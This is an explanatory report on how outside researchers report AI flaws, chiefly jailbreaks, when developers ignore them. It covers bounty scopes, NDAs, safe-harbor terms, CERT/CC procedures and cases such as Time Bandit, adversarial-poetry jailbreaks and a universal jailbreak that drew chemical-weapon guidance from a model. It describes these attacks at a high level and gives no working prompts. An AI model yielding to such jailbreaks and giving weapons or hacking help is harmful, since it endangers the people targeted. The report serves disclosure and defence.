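# Reporting AI safety findings to government bodies when companies do not respond

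## Who reports to whom, and what counts as no response

AI safety findings often come from people outside the company. A university researcher may discover that a model gives dangerous help its makers want it to refuse. A watchdog group may notice that a company released a model without a safety test it had promised. The finder usually contacts the company privately first. If the company does not answer, the finder can turn to a government institute, a neutral go-between, a regulator, a state attorney general or the public, and each can do something different with the information. Much of this system is new. The European Union, for instance, has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose AI models (models able to do many different tasks) only since August 2026.

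### Flaws, incidents and the people who find them

For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared twelve systems for reporting AI problems, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and found that researchers with something to report often knew neither what was reportable nor who should receive it. They define flaws and incidents broadly. A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a policy on the safety, security or other unwanted effects of an AI system, whether or not harm has occurred. An incident is a real event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation. For example, a chatbot has a flaw if it tends, late in long conversations, to tell users to stop taking their medication. If a user follows that advice and ends up in hospital, that is an incident. "Flaw" covers both what safety engineers might call a hazard and what security specialists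 call a software vulnerability.

Formal legal duties to report tend to apply to incidents. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes incident reporting, which means formally notifying a designated authority, from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. Reporting duties usually fall on companies. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires the companies that build high-risk AI systems, which the Act calls "providers", to report incidents. Someone outside the company who finds a flaw before it has hurt anyone is mostly reporting by choice.

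A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that it should refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, from nonuniversal ones, which work for only one or a few prompts. Developers have made both harder to find by adding classifiers, separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, so a harmful request must get past several systems, but some still do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, observe that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them.

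In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel classify the people who test models by their relationship to the developer. In-house staff are first-party evaluators and contractors are second-party. Third-party evaluators are outside researchers who have no contract with the developer, such as a doctoral student who probes a chatbot through an ordinary paid account. The student may have no contact inside the company and runs some legal risk, since terms of service can prohibit reverse engineering or automatic data collection. Longpre and Appel therefore want developers to offer a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow the company's rules for testing.

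A monitor is an organisation that checks whether developers meet their legal duties and keep their public commitments. It may never use the model itself. For example, a nonprofit might compare a company's safety policy with the test results the company published with its newest model, and find that a promised test is missing. This is a broken commitment that may involve no technical flaw, so the finding might be useful to a regulator but will be of little use to a body that handles software bugs.

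### Who can test, who can publish and who can fine

What a report can achieve depends heavily on the powers of its recipient. AI institutes are government bodies that test and study advanced AI. They have the most technical expertise relative to their legal power, since they cannot fine a company or ban a model themselves. The encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute* traces both the American and the British institute to the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses it. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in keeping with the White House campaign to replace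 the term "AI" that Hendrix (2026) describes in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* Reuters was already using the new name on 12 October, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

Neither name change gave the center power over companies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the 2025 reform as relief from regulation, and ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Lutnick as saying of AI models, "we're not going to regulate it." NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISSI as industry's main point of contact in the American government and lists its current tasks as testing, making voluntary agreements with developers, helping with voluntary standards,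 coordinating with other federal agencies, and arguing for American interests against foreign rules that Washington considers burdensome. The list does not include receiving flaw reports from outside researchers, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI has stopped publishing its research.

A coordinator is a neutral body that passes flaw reports to the affected companies and issues public notices. Coordinators cannot compel anyone either, but they can publish. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this for software since 1988. It puts pressure on companies by setting a deadline. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC by default publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists.

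The practice behind that date is coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately, the company gets a fixed period of secrecy (an embargo) to prepare a fix, and then the details become public. The embargo keeps attackers from learning of the flaw as soon as the company does, and the deadline keeps the company from putting off the repair indefinitely. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* reduces the process to two questions, what to do with the information and whom else to tell, which are repeated until there is nothing left to do and no one left to tell. Deciding whom to tell is harder for AI than for most software because flaws in one model often appear in similar models from other companies. Longpre and Appel warn that this makes early disclosure riskier, since a notice about one company's model can point attackers to a competitor's unrepaired model.

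Regulators and attorneys general can compel companies to act. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) dates its creation to a Commission decision of 24 January 2024, and the European Commission's *European AI Office* says it has more than 125 staff in six units, including one for AI safety and one for regulation and compliance. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's note, the Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million, or 15 percent of turnover, for a company with a turnover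 of €100 million.

A state attorney general, the chief law officer of an American state, can investigate a company and sue it under state laws, which generally forbid misleading consumers. The Commission can impose a fine itself, but an attorney general generally has to win in court or reach a settlement.

### Three kinds of silence

A report can go unanswered at three points. The developer may not answer the researcher, the developer may not answer the government body that takes the matter up, or the government body may not answer the person who reported. The consequences, and the people who could change them, differ in each case.

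**The developer does not answer the researcher.** CERT/CC's *Somebody Stops Replying* offers a test from computer security. A vendor (the company behind a product) counts as non-responsive when the reporter has tried repeatedly to reach it, it has been silent for at least two weeks, and the agreed embargo date has passed. If the two sides never set a date, at least six weeks must have passed since the vendor's last reply. The reporter may then bring in a coordinator or publish, preferably after sending the vendor a copy a few days ahead.

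This test assumes that the company has replied at least once, because the six weeks are counted from its last reply. The nearest case in CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* is a reporter who cannot find any way to contact the vendor. That reporter has the same two options but no set waiting period. How long to give an AI company that ignores a first email is therefore largely a matter of judgment.

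Silence is poor evidence of inaction, which is a good reason to err on the side of patience. CERT/CC recounts a 2015 case in which Ammar Askar published a flaw in the game Minecraft after its maker, Mojang, had ignored two requests for an update. Mojang had attempted a fix but had not tested it against the demonstration Askar supplied, and the fix did not work. Askar later wrote that a final warning before publication would probably have been appropriate.

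If the researcher lets the matter drop, the flaw may go unfixed. Other developers with the same flaw may not hear of it, since Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI companies share reports with competitors. The developer could change this most easily. Many companies offer only an email address, and Longpre and Appel ask for a dedicated reporting programme with a published policy and a way to track a report's progress. If the developer doesn't act, a coordinator can add a deadline, and lawmakers could require developers to answer.

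**The developer does not answer the government body.** The consequences depend on which body is asking. A company that ignores an AI institute breaks no order, because the institute works through voluntary agreements; only a legislature or another agency with its own powers could penalize the company. A company that ignores CERT/CC can expect a public notice if CERT/CC has taken the case and considers publication worthwhile. The strongest consequences come from a regulator, though they are not automatic. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the AI Office's first tool of choice, and says that the Office may use its formal powers if those talks are not enough. Those powers include requests for information, which are formal demands for documents or answers, and orders to restrict,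 withdraw or recall a model. The Commission decides when to move from dialogue to formal powers, so leaving a question unanswered in an informal dialogue does not lead directly to a fine.

**The government body does not answer the person who reported.** This silence is the hardest to interpret from outside, because the body may have lost the report, rejected it, or opened an inquiry it cannot discuss. CERT/CC reduces the uncertainty by notifying reporters when it declines a case, according to its procedure for handling reports. Its disclosure policy also promises to tell them about significant changes, as far as it can without revealing what others told it in confidence. A regulator in private talks with a company has at least as much reason for discretion, so a researcher who hears nothing from the AI Office cannot infer that it has done nothing. The Office may also be overloaded. Lawfare's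 *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for its enforcement work and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

By default, the reporter gets no explanation and can do little except try another body or go public. The receiving body could change that immediately by acknowledging reports and announcing when it closes a case. Lawmakers could go further and give reporters a right to a reply.

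### A running example

Suppose an outside researcher finds a universal jailbreak in a widely used chatbot, a single technique that gets the model to help with weapons, malware and fraud. The researcher emails the company a description and gets no reply.

The researcher now has several options and can take more than one. Publishing the technique is the only irreversible step, which is a reason to leave it until late.

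- **The company again, through another channel.** Longpre and colleagues note that developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, so the email may be sitting in the wrong inbox.
- **Other developers whose models may share the flaw.** This can mean filling in a new form each time, and the forms in the survey ranged from 7 fields to 53. FLARE-AI, the tool that Longpre and colleagues built, can send one report to many developers, coordinators and databases, but it does not format reports for regulators such as the AI Office.
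- **A coordinator.** CERT/CC can contact the company and set a publication date, or decline the case. It also accepts anonymous reports, as only three of the twelve surveyed systems do.
- **An AI institute.** CAISSI or the British AI Security Institute may have the skill to reproduce the jailbreak and a working contact at the company. Neither can order a fix.
- **The European AI Office**, if the company offers the model in the EU. The Office can demand answers, although the AI Act reserves the formal right to complain for downstream providers, companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's model.
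- **A state attorney general or another regulator**, if the jailbreak suggests that the company broke a law or misled its customers about its safeguards.
- **A monitor**, if the company had publicly promised to answer such reports or to block this kind of misuse.
- **The public.** The researcher can announce that the jailbreak exists and that the company has not replied, while keeping the technique itself private.

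## Reporting to the developer first

How a developer receives a report depends on the kind of flaw. Large AI companies generally pay outsiders who report ordinary security bugs, such as a way into another user's account, through bug bounties. Few have an equivalent for jailbreaks. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) analysed the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 percent had no established policy and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks. On AI flaws, 46 companies had clarified their position, 103 were restrictive and 115 were silent. Companies most often excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

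### What each developer accepts

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks in August 2026, and both rewarded only particular kinds of jailbreak.

OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public in March. The program pays for, among other things, attacks in which planted text takes over another person's AI agent, provided they work at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI may make exceptions, case by case, for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix.

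OpenAI has a private programme for jailbreaks that produce help with biological weapons. In July it made the programme ongoing and doubled the top reward to $50,000, for a universal jailbreak that defeats a predefined biosafety test (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers must apply, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The programme would pay nothing for a jailbreak that produced help with malware and fraud but not with biology. Researchers can earn far more for conventional security bugs. In November OpenAI raised the maximum reward for these to $172,000 including bonuses, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

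Anthropic has several reporting routes with different terms. Researchers accepted into its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* can earn up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. They too must sign an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher outside such programmes has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak of this kind. That may overstate the problem, because in January 2026 Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered a public form for universal jailbreaks related to biological threats, though it did not promise a reply.

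The terms are less restrictive for jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. After the American government suspended access to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting such jailbreaks in the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the programme pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without an NDA, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

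Under its security bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic does not pay rewards for other jailbreaks but asks researchers to email it enough detail to replicate them. It also promises in the policy to acknowledge submissions within three business days. Anthropic wrote that promise for security vulnerabilities, so someone who emails a jailbreak cannot safely rely on it.

Google has excluded jailbreaks from its reward programme since at least October 2023, when it listed them as out of scope and pointed to a separate channel for content problems (Google, 2023). Two years later it launched a dedicated AI reward programme, which also excluded them. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025), which announced the new programme, told researchers to report content-based safety concerns through the feedback tools inside Google's products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools.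 One was a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", which gave no acknowledgement and no way to track the report. The other was a form for reporting unlawful content, on which Google warns that submitting it does not guarantee action. Neither had a place to explain how a jailbreak works, rather than flag a particular answer.

Meta restricted its bounty to privacy and security issues, such as the extraction of training data, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). Barton-Cooper and Gleave still list Meta among the companies that exclude jailbreaks, along with xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI. A contact file on xAI's website, valid until June 2026, did at least direct jailbreak reports to a safety address, and it directed security bugs to a paid programme. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI promises to "take every report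 seriously" but gives no time for a reply.

Some of these exclusions borrow their logic from computer security. Google's 2023 rules excluded bad content that users generate in their own session. Under Microsoft's December 2024 bounty rules, prompt attacks typically earned no reward if only the attacker saw the output. This makes sense for ordinary software, since people who can affect only their own session have not attacked anyone. It works badly for jailbreaks, because someone who obtains weapons instructions in a private chat can use them against people who have never used the product.

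### Reports and their outcomes

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. Screenshots in the report showed several harmful responses, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear guidance on building a chemical weapon. According to an account published ten months later, Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

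This is the clearest documented case of a developer's silence about a jailbreak, but the only evidence is the reporter's own account, and xAI may have read the email and acted on it without replying. CERT/CC's test for a non-responsive vendor also requires repeated attempts at contact, and Barton-Cooper describes only one. Even so, the report went to the address xAI had chosen for such problems, and it concerned about as serious a harm as a chatbot can contribute to.

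Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel had a similar experience with several companies. Their paper, *Dark LLMs* (2025), discusses models released without safeguards or modified to remove them, and also reports a universal jailbreak that worked on several mainstream models. The researchers told major developers about the jailbreak and judged their responses often inadequate, which could mean a polite refusal or no answer.

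Reporting a flaw takes more work when many companies share it. In November 2025, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* that harmful requests written as poems got past the safeguards of many leading models. Across 25 models, handwritten poems succeeded 62 percent of the time on average, and requests converted into poems automatically succeeded about 43 percent of the time. The models came from nine developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Notifying all of them means finding nine contacts, and several of these companies have formal reporting programmes that do not accept jailbreaks.

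None of the nine developers commented to the news service MLex on the day of publication. Six had no immediate response, and MLex could not immediately reach the three Chinese companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI models' safety features can be circumvented with poetry, research finds*). This is weak evidence of how the developers treated the researchers, because press offices often take longer than a day to reply and do not repair models.

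A developer can also leave a flaw unfixed after learning about it. In spring 2026 the security firm LayerX told Anthropic about a simple way to get Claude to attack a computer network. Weeks later the loophole was still open, according to *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article republished in the Malaysian newspaper The Star. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Times that Claude has many layers of protection and that bypassing one does not bypass the others.

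Personal contacts at a developer make a reply more likely, but not necessarily a fix. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers before release and has contacts at others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, decide on their own when to fix problems, and do not guarantee that they will act.

### Why a company might not answer

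Scope rules are the simplest explanation for a company's failure to respond. A security team whose programme excludes jailbreaks can close a jailbreak report without deciding whether it is true. If no other team has a duty to reply, nobody at the company assesses the report.

Workload is another reason a company may not respond. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the company as blaming a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google has promised an update in early 2027. An inbox for AI safety reports is vulnerable to the same problem. Anyone can ask a chatbot to write a plausible jailbreak report, but checking whether the chemical instructions in it would work takes a chemist.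 A small team could easily miss an important report among many invalid ones.

Google also argues on principle that a reward programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". An engineer can usually fix an ordinary bug by correcting an identifiable piece of code, but a jailbreak exploits the way a model has learned to refuse, and Google's remedy is more safety training for the whole model. Kotsovinos and Flynn add that the in-product button records details, such as the user's context and the model version, that Google's safety teams need for a diagnosis and that an emailed description may lack. Google said in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that it would give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to classify their impact and recognise duplicates.

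OpenAI made much the same case in a 2024 version of its security bounty rules, writing that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and sending them to a separate form. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, pointing out that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Both positions can be true, because a developer may be able to block one technique within days but need years to reduce the underlying weakness that lets people keep finding new ones.

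The later bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic also suggest an answer to Google's worry about assessment. Both companies gave researchers a fixed set of questions that the model should refuse, which made jailbreaks easier to judge. Google's argument is a reasonable case against paying for every jailbreak, but it does not justify failing to acknowledge a researcher who reports a serious one.

Sometimes the company has decided that a fix would have too many drawbacks. The New York Times article suggests this as a reason for leaving loopholes like LayerX's open, since a safeguard that stops criminals from using Claude to attack a network could also stop a company from testing its own defences. The developer could still explain this to the person who reported the problem, but it would be admitting that it is leaving a known weakness in place.

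The developer usually decides how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic, for example, pays for biological jailbreaks on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric and its own discretion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that such arrangements give companies an incentive to understate severity, because developers like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing. Researchers cannot easily contest a low rating without seeing the rubric.

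Anthropic's draft scale for hacking-related jailbreaks is more open. It runs from 0 to 4 and combines four measures: how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it. Anthropic can raise the resulting score but not lower it. This limits how far Anthropic can understate a problem, although it still assigns the points itself.

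The first measure can also lead to honest disagreement. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak scores zero because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, but it would be serious if no other tool could. A researcher who sees a model doing something forbidden may therefore expect an urgent response to a report that the company reasonably regards as trivial.

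The least flattering explanation is legal liability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits can deter developers from documenting risks, because the record might help someone prove negligence. If a model helps a criminal carry out an attack and the victims sue, an internal message that confirms the jailbreak and rates it as severe would help them show that the company knew of the danger. A company can avoid creating such a message by never evaluating the report.

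The evidence for this motive is indirect. OpenAI testified in April 2026 in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, and withdrew its support after public criticism. Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start. This suggests that AI companies care about liability, but not that any of them has ignored a report because of it. Silence would also be an unreliable defence, because the researcher would still have a copy of the email, and a court might think worse of a company that ignored a warning than of one that investigated it.

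### Agreements that can bar a researcher from telling a government

Suppose the researcher with the universal jailbreak joins a private bounty programme, submits the finding and hears nothing for three months. The programme's NDA may forbid the obvious next step, which is to tell a government AI institute or a regulator.

Participants in Anthropic's biological programme may not disclose any jailbreak outside it without the company's express consent, even after Anthropic has fixed the problem. The NDA for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* is similarly broad, covering all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that such agreements indefinitely prevent researchers from telling governments or other developers what they found. It is unclear whether a court would enforce one against somebody who had warned a public authority about a weapons risk,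 but few independent researchers will want to bear the legal costs of finding out.

A company's silence can count as a refusal to allow publication under the reporting platform's rules. HackerOne, which hosts bounty programmes for many companies, including Anthropic, lets its customers disable public disclosure. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, a researcher in a programme with disclosure disabled can ask for permission to publish, but the report stays secret if the customer does not respond.

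Researchers can face an open-ended wait even if they have signed nothing. In its May 2026 security policy, Anthropic says it supports the right to publish, but asks researchers not to tell any third party about a vulnerability until it has confirmed in writing that they may. The policy sets no deadline for that confirmation. CERT/CC's default is to disclose after 45 days, whether or not the developer replies. Under its 2024 rules, OpenAI aimed to authorise disclosure within 90 days of a report.

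Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a jailbreak should stay secret while the developer prepares a fix, but they object to how long the NDA restrictions last and how much they cover. They propose that NDAs continue to protect full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period. They also want explicit exceptions that let researchers inform government institutions and report a jailbreak to other developers whose models it affects.

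The second exception would settle the legal question of whether a researcher who has reported a shared jailbreak to one developer may report it to the next, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave say is unclear under the present agreements. The terms for ordinary security bugs are more relaxed. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* says that researchers are free to report similar vulnerabilities in other services and that the company will never try to restrict this. Anthropic's programme for hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5 gives the same freedom, so at least one developer has found such terms workable for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute these terms mainly to the pressure Anthropic was under after the government's intervention.

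Until the agreements change, a researcher who first reports through an open inbox or public form remains freer to approach a government than one who first signs an NDA, but may forgo a reward that could be $35,000 or $50,000. Some people evidently don't think the reward is worth signing an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote an online commenter with relevant interests who wrote that signing one in this area "is a lot to ask". They also note that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X instead.

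### The state of safe-harbor promises

A researcher who avoids NDAs still has to worry about the developer's terms of service. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre et al., Stanford HAI, 2025) draws on a review of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. Their terms often prohibited safety research, so a person who jailbroke a model to study its dangers risked losing their account or being sued. Many prominent AI companies had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. The brief describes their progress as uneven, with more rewards for security research than for safety research.

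*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper by 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security and policy, sets out what a better system would need. In their summary, Longpre and Appel list legal language that developers could adopt to protect good-faith testers, bounties for more than security flaws, and a central body to pass on reports. The paper also includes a standard form for flaw reports, on which the researcher identifies the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw and names the policy it violates. For harmful outputs, the researcher should also state how often they appear. This is particularly useful because a model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single screenshot does not show whether the problem is common.

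The main development since then is a voluntary safe harbor for good-faith AI research, which HackerOne (2026) published in January 2026 for its customers to adopt. A company that adopts it promises to treat such research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party sues. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. HackerOne named no adopters in its announcement.

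HackerOne introduced its framework for good-faith AI research partly because official protection is uncertain. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". A chatbot user who gets a forbidden answer by rephrasing a question has not broken into anything in the usual sense, so it is unclear whether this counts as security research.

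Companies' own promises leave similar gaps. Anthropic's May 2026 policy includes a safe harbor for people who look for vulnerabilities according to its rules, but those rules exclude jailbreaks from the programme. OpenAI's 2024 rules were clearer and separated protection from payment. OpenAI did not pay for jailbreaks under its security bounty, but its safe harbor expressly covered research on model issues that followed the policy.

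State legislators have focused so far on developers' duties. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, Disclose.io (2026) examined ten measures, four of them already law, in seven American states. None contained a safe harbor for authorised security research that uses an advanced model as a tool. Such research is narrower than testing the model itself, but Disclose.io's concern also applies to outside testers. A developer with a legal duty to prevent cyberattacks has one more reason to block a suspicious-looking request, and most of the measures give it no reason to check first whether the person had permission.

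## Coordinators that publish without waiting for the company

A researcher who gets no answer from a developer can take the report to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which publishes on its own schedule. CERT/CC built this process for software bugs and has also used it for jailbreaks.

### How a report moves through CERT/CC

CERT/CC runs its cases in the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a web platform where its staff, the reporter and the affected companies can discuss a flaw privately. Anyone can submit a report through the VINCE page, with or without an account. Longpre and colleagues count 13 required fields in the form, which includes a question about whether the reporter has already published the flaw or soon will. In older documentation, CERT/CC promises a response within three days.

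CERT/CC staff try to verify the report and then decide whether to take the case. They can turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or because they lack time. According to CERT/CC, they consider whether the vendor has been silent for about two weeks and whether the flaw affects several vendors, which one person would struggle to coordinate. A universal jailbreak that a chatbot company has ignored would meet the first condition and quite possibly the second. The reporter can check the case's status in VINCE. CERT/CC's *For Reporters* explains that an accepted case changes from "pending" to "open", but "closed" can mean either that CERT/CC declined the case or that it finished the work.

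Anyone who submits a report to CERT/CC accepts that it has the final say over coordination and what appears on its website. The reporter still owns the information and may publish it at any time. These terms restrict reporters far less than the NDAs in AI companies' private bounty programmes.

CERT/CC next contacts the vendor and passes on the reporter's name unless the reporter objects. It usually sets a deadline of 45 days, which it announced to a security mailing list in 2000 and has used since (CERT/CC, 2000). Under the formal policy, the 45 days run from the initial report, but under the step-by-step guide they run from the first attempt to reach the vendor. If CERT/CC first writes to a company on 1 March, the default publication date under the guide is 15 April.

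If the vendor replies, CERT/CC helps it develop and test a fix and warn companies whose products depend on the flawed one. If it doesn't, CERT/CC tries to alert those companies itself, sends the vendor a reminder and publishes. CERT/CC usually shares a draft one to two weeks before publishing, between 1 and 8 April in this example.

CERT/CC publishes earlier than scheduled if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if a fix requires changes to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. Its guidance also lists a vendor's failure to respond as a reason to release early. CERT/CC may also decide not to publish at all.

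CERT/CC's public notice, called a Vulnerability Note, describes the flaw, its impact and any solution. It also lists each vendor's date of notification, status and any statement. CERT/CC reproduces these statements almost verbatim, even when it disagrees with them, and can add its own comment.

Each vendor's status in the notice is "Affected", "Not Affected" or "Unknown". "Unknown" is the default and normally covers vendors that never replied, but CERT/CC also uses it for vendors it could not contact. According to CERT/CC's *For Vendors*, a company can also choose "Unknown" itself while it investigates, or because its own policy defines the terms differently. An "Unknown" status with a notification date and no vendor statement is the closest the notice comes to a public record that a vendor never replied, but it does not prove that.

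### Who funds CERT/CC, and what CISA does

CERT/CC is part of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre sponsored by the Department of Defense. Its vulnerability notices carry the line "Sponsored by CISA", the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The machine-readable version of one notice lists the issuing authority as "CERT/CC under DHS/CISA". CERT/CC is therefore neutral between companies but depends on the American government for money.

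CISA also coordinates disclosure itself through its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. It collects reports, analyses them with the vendor, works on a fix, allows time for users to install it where necessary, and then publishes. If a vendor is unresponsive or refuses to set a reasonable timetable, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to contact it. CISA keeps these reports out of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which federal agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret for their own use.

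CERT/CC and CISA used to share VINCE, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities. On 17 September 2026 CISA launched a replacement, VINCE-NT, which it hosts and manages itself. CISA planned to move active cases within weeks and keep historical ones in the old system (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). Poireault (2026) writes in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* that people who report flaws to CISA should now use VINCE-NT. CERT/CC has not closed its own operation. On 16 November it published *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (CERT/CC, 2026) on a website that still offered a reporting form and a link to VINCE. It is unclear how the two organisations will divide new AI cases.

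Neither organisation can order a developer to fix a model. CISA issues binding directives only to federal agencies. *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* concerns the agencies' own disclosure policies, and a 2026 directive gives them as little as three days to deal with the most critical flaws that attackers are exploiting, according to Disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026). CISA relies on persuasion with suppliers. Executive Gov quotes Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, as saying that the agency "encourages suppliers" to set up disclosure programmes.

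### Two notices about jailbreaks

David Kuszmar, a freelance AI security researcher, found a ChatGPT jailbreak known as "Time Bandit" in November 2024. heise online's *ChatGPT*, a news report that draws on the security site BleepingComputer, describes several attempts to report it. Kuszmar contacted OpenAI, which pointed to its bug bounty on Bugcrowd, but the bounty excluded jailbreaks, as SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics* notes. Several American authorities, including the FBI, showed no interest. Kuszmar and BleepingComputer then approached OpenAI together, again without success. Kuszmar finally went to CERT/CC, which got through to OpenAI.

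CERT/CC notified OpenAI of a ChatGPT-4o jailbreak on 16 December 2024 and published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) 45 days later, on 30 January 2025. Its staff had reproduced the jailbreak several times. They wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the flaw, and they quoted an OpenAI spokesperson's thanks for the disclosure. But in the vendor record at the bottom of the notice, OpenAI's status is "Unknown" and the space for a statement is empty. OpenAI probably answered by another route and never completed its record.

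It may also have been too generous to call the jailbreak "mitigated." SC Media cites BleepingComputer's finding that it still worked on the morning of publication, and heise online reports that it continued to work with small changes after OpenAI had responded. The case is good evidence that a coordinator can get an answer when a lone researcher cannot, although journalists' interest may have helped. It is much weaker evidence that a coordinator can get a jailbreak fixed.

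The second notice, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), covers one jailbreak from Kuszmar and another from Jacob Liddle. The first worked on eight companies' chatbots and the second on seven of those. CERT/CC judged each jailbreak low in severity on its own, but was concerned that almost identical wording worked on so many systems.

Only DeepSeek has a statement on file, dated three weeks after CERT/CC notified it. DeepSeek wrote that the supposed internal information in the example was a hallucination, so nothing had leaked. It called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving its safeguards. Its status for the first jailbreak is "Not Affected". That is odd, because DeepSeek accepted that the finding was a jailbreak, and CERT/CC's current guidance reserves the label for products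 to which a flaw never applied.

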